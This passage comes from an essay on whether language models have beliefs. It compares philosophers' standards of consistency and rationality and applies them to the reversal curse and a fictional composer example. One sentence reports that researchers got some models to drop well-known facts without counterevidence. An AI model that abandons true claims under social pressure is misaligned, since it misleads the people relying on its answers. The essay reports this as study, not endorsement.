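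Other changes are predictable but can be explained without fragments. When a model's advice changed because the prompt stated the chance of failure instead of the chance of success, the advice nearly always became more cautious, so two rows would predict the change well. But both rows would contain the same odds, because every prompt supplied them. The wording probably changed what the models paid attention to, not what information they could use.

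The theory of fragmented belief is least promising when an irrelevant detail changes the answer. A remark about having had coffee made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts less coherent, but it is hard to see what condition the remark belongs to or what information the model gains or loses by reading it. Plain paraphrases also changed small models' decisions in about a fifth of moral and medical dilemmas. Unless someone finds a feature shared by the paraphrases that have the same effect, a table for these models will need a row for nearly every wording. The theory would then not help defend the claim that these models have beliefs about those dilemmas.

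Researchers could also look for fragments in Bendaña and Mandelbaum's stronger sense. A dog that has learned in one room to expect food when a bell rings can unlearn this in a second room, but the response often returns when the dog goes back to the first. Bendaña and Mandelbaum think the retraining left another copy of the association untouched. To test a model similarly, researchers could train it on a single kind of question to correct a false belief, then give it other kinds of task. If the old belief reappeared throughout one kind of task, including in inferences and decisions that depended on it, the model would probably have had a second copy. If it reappeared only under a few unrelated wordings, the correction would just have generalised badly.

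## How much consistency does belief require?

Elga and Rayo would ascribe a belief to someone whose access table predicts enough of what a believer would do, but they don't say how much is enough. One right answer isn't enough, since a parrot can give one. Belief can't require perfect consistency either, since people have beliefs without being perfectly consistent. Philosophers have proposed several standards between these extremes, and a model can meet one and fail another.

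### Why belief needs some rationality

Donald Davidson tied belief to rationality because of how we find out what people think. Suppose you meet a woman whose language you don't know. She says "plu" when rain starts, and you guess it means "it's raining". Your guess assumes that she notices the rain, believes what she sees and says what she believes. If she also said "plu" on dry days and denied it in storms, you would have no reason to translate it that way or to credit her with any particular belief about the weather. Davidson concluded that we can't interpret someone at all unless we take most of her beliefs to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, add that Davidson thought isolated states that didn't cohere with one another wouldn't really be beliefs.

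The argument is weaker for language models, because we already know what their words mean. But part of it still applies. If a model affirms and denies a sentence equally often, with no pattern, we have no reason to pick either answer as the one it believes.

Daniel Dennett linked belief to rationality because we use beliefs to predict behavior. To predict a chess computer's next move, we can assume that it wants to win, work out what it should believe about the board, and expect the best move. This method depends on assuming rationality, since a belief predicts an action only if the believer acts sensibly on it. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) quotes Dennett's description of this view as "the broadest liberalism", since even a chess computer can qualify as a believer. Dennett still thought beliefs were real patterns, not fictions, and that we would miss them if we described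 only the machinery.

Neither reason requires perfect rationality, as Christopher Cherniak argued in *Minimal Rationality* (1986). A perfectly rational believer would never hold inconsistent beliefs, but no finite mind could check for this. Checking 100 independent beliefs with a truth table, which has a row for every combination of true and false, would involve 2¹⁰⁰ rows. A computer that checked a billion billion rows a second would need about 40,000 years. Cherniak required only that a believer do some of what makes sense given its beliefs and desires, and that it sometimes remove conflicts between its beliefs.

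This standard is realistic, but it doesn't specify which failures matter. Someone can believe the axioms of geometry without seeing that a difficult theorem follows from them. The step from "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" to "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" is about as short as an inference can be, so failing to make it counts more strongly against belief.

A believer may also need to be able to change its mind. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss the philosopher Grace Helton's argument that a state that can't change in response to evidence isn't a belief. She reasons that people ought to revise a belief when the evidence against it is strong, and that nobody can be obliged to do what they can't do. A model's weights stay fixed while people use it, which seems to rule out belief. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that models do respond to evidence in the prompt.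 They suggest that Helton's argument at most rules out lasting beliefs in the weights and leaves room for temporary ones in the activations.

### Neither believing nor failing to believe

In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel describes a man called Ben who reads in an email that the bridge he takes to work will be shut for a month. He realises at once that he needs another route. The next day he drives towards the bridge anyway, and remembers the email only when he sees it. He does the same thing the day after.

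Philosophers have described such cases in four ways. Ben might believe that the bridge is shut and be driving out of habit. He might believe that it's open, despite what he says. He might switch between the two beliefs, or hold both at once. Schwitzgebel rejects all four and calls this a case of in-between belief, in which it isn't quite right to say either that Ben believes the bridge is shut or that he doesn't. An accurate description has to include what Ben tends to do in different circumstances.

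Schwitzgebel compares this to a computer that runs well except just after it has printed something. He can tell his son, who wants to play games on a plane, that the computer is stable, but he should tell a friend who wants to print her dissertation that it isn't. A simple answer can be good enough for one purpose even when no simple answer is right in general.

Schwitzgebel is a dispositionalist, but he argues that all the leading theories allow for in-between belief. An internal state can play part of a belief's causal role, and behaviour can partly fit the pattern that an interpreter looks for. So even if it isn't quite right to say that a model believes something, the sceptic can't conclude from that alone that the model doesn't believe it.

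Some missing behaviour doesn't count against belief. A man who believes the ice is thin may not warn the other skaters because he would enjoy watching them fall through. A model may fail to state a fact because it has run out of tokens, or because someone told it to lie. But we have to limit which excuses we accept for missing behaviour, or we could say that anyone believed anything. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make it useless to say that someone has the belief. By this rule, "the question contained the word 'not'" is a poor excuse, because if a belief stopped guiding a model's answers whenever someone used that word, knowing about the belief wouldn't help us much.

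### Five conditions for belief*

Consistency isn't enough for belief on Schwitzgebel's theory, because believing something includes being disposed to have certain experiences. Someone who believes that plaid dungarees are hideous tends to feel revolted by them as well as to refuse to wear them. A system without experiences could be at most an in-between believer, however reliable its answers were.

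Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, expects people to disagree for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious. He therefore introduces the term belief* (pronounced "belief-star", if anyone bothers) for a state with the behavioural marks of belief, whether or not there is any consciousness. A language model has the belief* that p if

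1. it consistently says p, or something similar, when someone asks about p directly
2. it often says p when p is relevant to something else it is writing
3. it rarely denies p, denies what obviously follows from p, or writes as if it didn't know
4. when p and its other beliefs* obviously imply something that matters for what it is about to write, it usually says so or becomes readier to
5. these tendencies are fairly stable unless it receives new evidence against p.

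Words such as "consistently" and "rarely" are vague, and Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage, because belief is vague too.

In early 2025 he judged that models did not generally meet the conditions. He asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron. It then worked out that the element must have atomic number 27, said that this was iron, listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. These statements were all in a single reply, so the conflict was not a disagreement between two instances. On other occasions, Claude got the question right. ChatGPT 4.5 also gave inconsistent answers about whether waffles are better than eggs.

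Schwitzgebel thought models probably did have beliefs* about common knowledge. For example, they very consistently answered that Paris is the capital of France, and they used that fact in inferences. He didn't expect to find a sharp line between such facts and those on which a model's answers vary.

Newer models do much better on the first condition, at least for easy questions like those in Humanity's First Exam. The fifth condition looks harder to meet, because Sokol and colleagues persuaded even some 2026 models to abandon well-known facts without offering any counterevidence. But those conversations were long and unusual, and the condition requires only fair stability.

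### Four criteria for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs inside the model instead. They think a model's behaviour is too limited to reveal its beliefs, while researchers can inspect and alter everything in its network. They propose four criteria for treating an internal state as a belief:

- **Accuracy.** On questions where we would expect the model to have true beliefs, the state should usually mark truths as true and falsehoods as false.
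- **Coherence.** The state should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike. It should also give sensible results for negations and for sentences joined by "and".
- **Uniformity.** Researchers should be able to read the state in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or people.
- **Use.** The model should rely on the state, in the way that a believer relies on a belief, when it produces text.

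Herrmann and Levinstein require accuracy, even though beliefs can be false, because true beliefs should help to explain why models do so well. They don't require a model to be right about free will or the future of the economy. An interpreter likewise starts with simple questions, such as whether it's raining, before turning to harder ones, such as monetary policy.

A researcher could test whether a model uses an internal state by pushing its activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model then advised someone going out in the rain to take a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it probably relied on that state.

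The uniformity criterion mainly helps researchers. If every topic needed its own probe, they could read a model's beliefs only on topics where they already knew the answers. Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model might track truth in a more piecemeal way and would then have beliefs in some sense. A model that fails the criterion may therefore still have beliefs that are hard to study.

Herrmann and Levinstein's four criteria all come in degrees, and none is enough alone. Herrmann and Levinstein require only enough coherence to make it useful to speak of belief, and they leave open whether a belief has to last. A model could therefore meet all four criteria and still fail Schwitzgebel's fifth condition.

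### Which models can be irrational?

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) calls a toaster arational, meaning that the rules of rationality don't apply to it, so it is neither rational nor irrational. Before we criticise a model for contradicting itself, we need to know whether those rules apply to it.

For Hofweber and colleagues, whether a language model has beliefs depends on how developers trained it. A belief is supposed to be true, so someone who falsely believes that he is the head chef of a French restaurant has made a mistake, while someone who only imagines it has not. The internal states of a base model are supposed to help predict text. They can do this well while representing something false, and a model that reproduces the contradictions in its training text is working as intended. Hofweber and colleagues therefore deny that base models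 generally have beliefs. Training for truthfulness can give the same kind of state the purpose of being true, and a false or contradictory state is then defective.

For credences, they use an argument by the philosopher James Joyce to connect truth with coherence. Each credence gets a penalty equal to the square of its distance from 1 if the claim is true, or from 0 if it is false. In the river and salt flat trials, Gemini's answer frequencies corresponded to credences of 0.01 and at most 0.37. If we take the second as 0.37, adding 0.31 to each makes them coherent.

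| Credence that the river is further south | Credence that the salt flat is | Total penalty if the river is | Total penalty if the salt flat is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.37 | 1.117 | 0.397 |
| 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.925 | 0.205 |

The coherent credences have the lower penalty whichever place is further south. Joyce proved that incoherent credences always have a coherent rival with a lower penalty whatever the truth turns out to be, so anything that aims at the truth has a reason to be coherent.

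Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to get from a model's token probabilities to its credence in a proposition. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and compare the total probability of all the ways of agreeing with that of all the ways of disagreeing:

credence in p = P(agree) / (P(agree) + P(disagree))

If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing with a claim, a 20% chance of disagreeing and a 20% chance of declining to answer, we can leave out the refusals and calculate its credence as 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. This handles evasive answers well, but it uses only one wording of the question. If another wording would give 0.4, we can't determine the model's credence this way.

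Herrmann and Levinstein would resist the sharp line between kinds of training, since they think that even a system trained only to predict text may need to keep track of what is true. They focus on what an internal state does rather than on its purpose, which is what matters to Hofweber and colleagues. Base models and assistants are also hard to separate by their behaviour, since Arcuschin and colleagues found only slightly more conflicting answers in a Llama base model than in its assistant counterpart. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that their own view faces a difficulty because human raters reward what they believe to be true, even when it is false.

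The toaster also shows why a sceptic can't argue that a model lacks beliefs because it has broken a rule for beliefs. Only beliefs can break such a rule, so a model that has broken one has beliefs. The sceptic has to say instead that the model's answers don't express beliefs and so broke no rule. This doesn't help the defender much, because calling the model irrational assumes that it has beliefs, which the sceptic denies.

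Inconsistency is hard to interpret even in a model trained for truthfulness. The model may have failed to be coherent, or it may have accurately learned the contradictions in its training text. Hofweber and colleagues suggest separating these explanations by training a model from scratch on text in which researchers control the amount of contradiction. In a related experiment, the model's probabilities seemed to vary with how incoherent its training text was.

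### Do easy mistakes rule out belief?

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT literally has beliefs, knowledge and desires. They start from what it appears to do, such as understand and answer questions. They think its failures can show what its mind is like without showing that it has no mind. Eight-year-olds also contradict themselves and make things up, but we don't doubt that they have beliefs.

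Some kinds of irrationality even require beliefs. Confirmation bias, for example, is a tendency to defend what one already believes, so someone without beliefs couldn't have it. Cappelen and Dever are right about this, but their point supports attributing beliefs to a model only if the model's failures are of that kind. The reversal curse is a failure to retrieve information, which can also occur in something without beliefs, such as a filing cabinet.

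They consider three ways in which a model's mistakes might be worse than ours. It might make too many, its mistakes might be too wild, or it might fail at things that are too easy. The reversal curse is the best example of failing at something too easy. They suspect that people would also show the reversal curse to some extent. Someone interested in Tom Cruise may remember his mother's name when asked about him, but not think of him when asked about her. That is plausible for old knowledge, but the students Kahana tested recalled newly learned pairs equally well in both directions.

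Their better reply is that tasks that are easy for us may not be easy for a model. When people look at the inside of a hollow mask, they see a face that bulges outwards. We don't conclude that they can't see, because nearly all the faces they meet do bulge outwards. Similarly, which conditions are normal for a model may depend on its training. But we need an independent reason to call a condition abnormal, because if "normal" just meant "whatever the model gets right", no failure could count against it.

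Cappelen and Dever's example of a safecracker suggests that inconsistency counts less against belief when it follows a pattern. Suppose he fails to open a safe, and his accomplices find that he can open mechanical and digital locks but not biometric ones. They can still use this to choose which banks to rob. If nobody can find a pattern in his failures, there is little use in saying that he can open some locks. GPT-3's reversal failures are like his failures with biometric locks, because anyone who knows the order of the training text can predict them. The change in GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts after a remark about coffee is much less predictable.

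Goldstein and Levinstein are more cautious defenders. They find it natural to explain what coding agents do by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. These agents plan a change to a program, edit several files, run tests and revise the plan when a test fails. But the user chooses the goal, the agent often remembers nothing from earlier sessions, and its tendencies come from several sources that may compete, including its training and instructions. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that models represent the world, but they leave open whether models have beliefs.

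### One fact under eight standards

The largest GPT-3 model that Berglund and colleagues trained could name Uriah Hawthorne from a description of *Abyssal Melodies* but could not identify the piece from his name. The table applies different standards to the claim that the model believes Hawthorne composed the piece.

| Standard | Does it believe this? | What decides the matter |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect consistency | No | It can't answer the reversed question |
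| Davidson | Doubtful | It has few other beliefs about Hawthorne for this one to fit |
| Dennett | Only if this predicts new behaviour | Researchers haven't tested what else it does with the fact |
| Cherniak | Unclear | It generalises to new wordings but misses a very easy inference |
| Schwitzgebel | In-between at best | It has some of a believer's dispositions, and perhaps no experiences |
| Herrmann and Levinstein | Unknown | Nobody has looked for a suitable internal state |
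| Hofweber and colleagues | Probably not | Its training rewarded predicting text, not being truthful |
| Cappelen and Dever | Probably | It answers the question, and its failure has an explanation |

The model probably doesn't have the belief* either. It fails the first condition whenever the question names Hawthorne, and it fails the second if it would leave the piece out of a programme note about him.

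Some of these answers would change if the model used the fact in more ways. Suppose it also rejected the claim that someone else wrote the piece and addressed an invitation to Hawthorne. Dennett would then have good reason to ascribe the belief, and Cherniak would have a better reason than before. Someone who required perfect consistency would still deny the belief, because the model would still fail the reversed question. For Hofweber and colleagues, further training for truthfulness could change the answer even if the model gave exactly the same replies about Hawthorne.

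Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria might be lenient about the reversal curse. To test coherence, they would give the model complete sentences and read its activations. A model reading "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" doesn't have to recall either name, so it could mark the sentence as true using the link it has, from the piece to the composer.

The standards differ much less on whether GPT-5 believes a well-known fact, because GPT-5 answers reversed questions almost as well as direct ones when it can reason first. Anyone who still denies that it believes such a fact is probably objecting because of consciousness or the purpose of its training, rather than the reversal curse.

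### Is "knows" harder to earn than "believes"?

If knowing something requires believing it, ChatGPT can't know that Paris is the capital of France without believing it. Yet many people who would hesitate to say that ChatGPT believes this will readily say that it knows it.

People who say a language model knows something may mean only that it contains the information, as an encyclopedia does, which isn't enough for the model itself to know anything.

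Inconsistency is a bigger problem for knowledge than for belief, because knowledge in the stricter sense requires being right without luck. Suppose a model gives the right dose of a drug under seven out of ten ordinary wordings of the question. A nurse who uses one of the seven gets the right dose, but she could easily have got a wrong one. We might say that the model has some confidence in the right dose, but we shouldn't say that it knows the dose.

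Cappelen and Dever think models know many things, because this is the obvious explanation for how they answer so many questions correctly. A critic could object that knowledge requires evidence, and ask what evidence ChatGPT has that Ulaanbaatar is the capital of Mongolia. Cappelen and Dever doubt that its evidence is simply a statement it read in training, because it couldn't yet understand English. They suggest that its inclination to continue a text with this answer may itself be evidence. Similarly, a fluent speaker can tell that a sentence is ungrammatical because it sounds wrong to her, and this feeling is good evidence because long exposure to the language shaped it.

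If that is right, consistency matters even more, because an inclination that reverses when the question is reworded is poor evidence for either answer. A model could have this sort of knowledge only on matters where its inclinations are steady and usually right.

A few philosophers think someone can know something without believing it. In 1966, Colin Radford imagined a man, Jean, who correctly says when Queen Elizabeth I died but thinks he is guessing, because he has forgotten that he once learned the date. Radford held that Jean knows the date although he doesn't believe his answer. A model that reliably gives a right answer but abandons it as soon as someone objects is a little like Jean. But one could equally say that Jean has a belief he isn't aware of, or that he doesn't know the date until he remembers learning it.

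### Six ways to describe the same model

The words used to describe a model affect what readers expect it to do. The table compares six descriptions of how GPT-3 relates to the fact about Hawthorne.

| Description | What it leads us to expect | What it may wrongly suggest |
|---|---|---|
| "It believes that Hawthorne composed the piece" | It will say so, draw conclusions from it and act on it in most situations | It can also say what Hawthorne composed, and it feels sure |
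| "It believes* this" | The same behaviour, with or without experience | The same things, if readers ignore the asterisk |
| "It quasi-believes this" | Its behaviour makes sense as a believer's | It has a faint or partial form of real belief |
| "It partly believes this" | It will do some of what a believer would do | It is unsure who composed the piece |
| "It believes this when the question describes the piece" | It will answer questions of that type correctly | It never uses the fact in other situations |
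| "It writes 'Uriah Hawthorne' after descriptions of the piece" | It will write the same words after similar prompts | Nothing more general explains the words |

Plain "believes" is the most informative description when it is true, because it lets us predict behaviour that nobody has tested yet. The word is reasonable in the Paris and France case but misleading in the Hawthorne case. "Believes*" removes the implication of consciousness but requires just as much consistency. Schwitzgebel expects people to eventually forget the asterisk, so that "believes" comes to mean what "believes*" means now.

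Chalmers's "quasi-belief" is close to belief*. A system has a quasi-belief if we can interpret its behaviour as a believer's, whether or not it really believes anything. The term is useful for predicting what a model will do without first settling what belief is. But anyone who uses it must still decide, as interpretationists must, how many wrong predictions an interpretation can make before we should reject it.

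Ascribing belief by degree suits mixed cases better. Shevlin suggests describing belief along several dimensions, such as how well a state responds to evidence, how widely it figures in inference and how much feeling goes with it. He points to people with Capgras delusion, who insist that an impostor has replaced a close relative but often have no account of who did it or why. Their conviction is firm but poorly connected to the rest of what they think. A single number for degree of belief would hide this and could be confused with credence, since GPT-3 can give Hawthorne's name with near certainty and still have only part of what belief requires.

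Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, call a model's beliefs consistent only relative to a set of questions. They measure how much the model's score varies when they draw new samples from that set, and warn that the results may not carry over to other kinds of question. In one test, a model that accepts "Birds have wings" and "A blackbird is a bird" should also accept "Blackbirds have wings". A model that said yes to everything would get full marks for coherence on this test, so a good score does not always indicate belief.

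For the reversal curse, an ascription tied to a type of question is the most useful of the six, because a reader can learn from it both what GPT-3 can do and where it will fail. It is much less useful for a model whose failures follow no stable pattern.

Avoiding mental terms is safest when researchers know only what a model wrote in a few trials, but it makes more general behaviour harder to predict. For example, the description "It writes 'Paris' after 'The capital of France is'" doesn't lead anyone to expect that a travel-booking agent will choose a flight to Paris for someone who has a meeting in the French capital. Some people say instead that the model is only playing a character who believes things. Shevlin replies that we explain an actor's performance by what the actor really knows and intends, so the comparison raises the question of what explains the model's performance.
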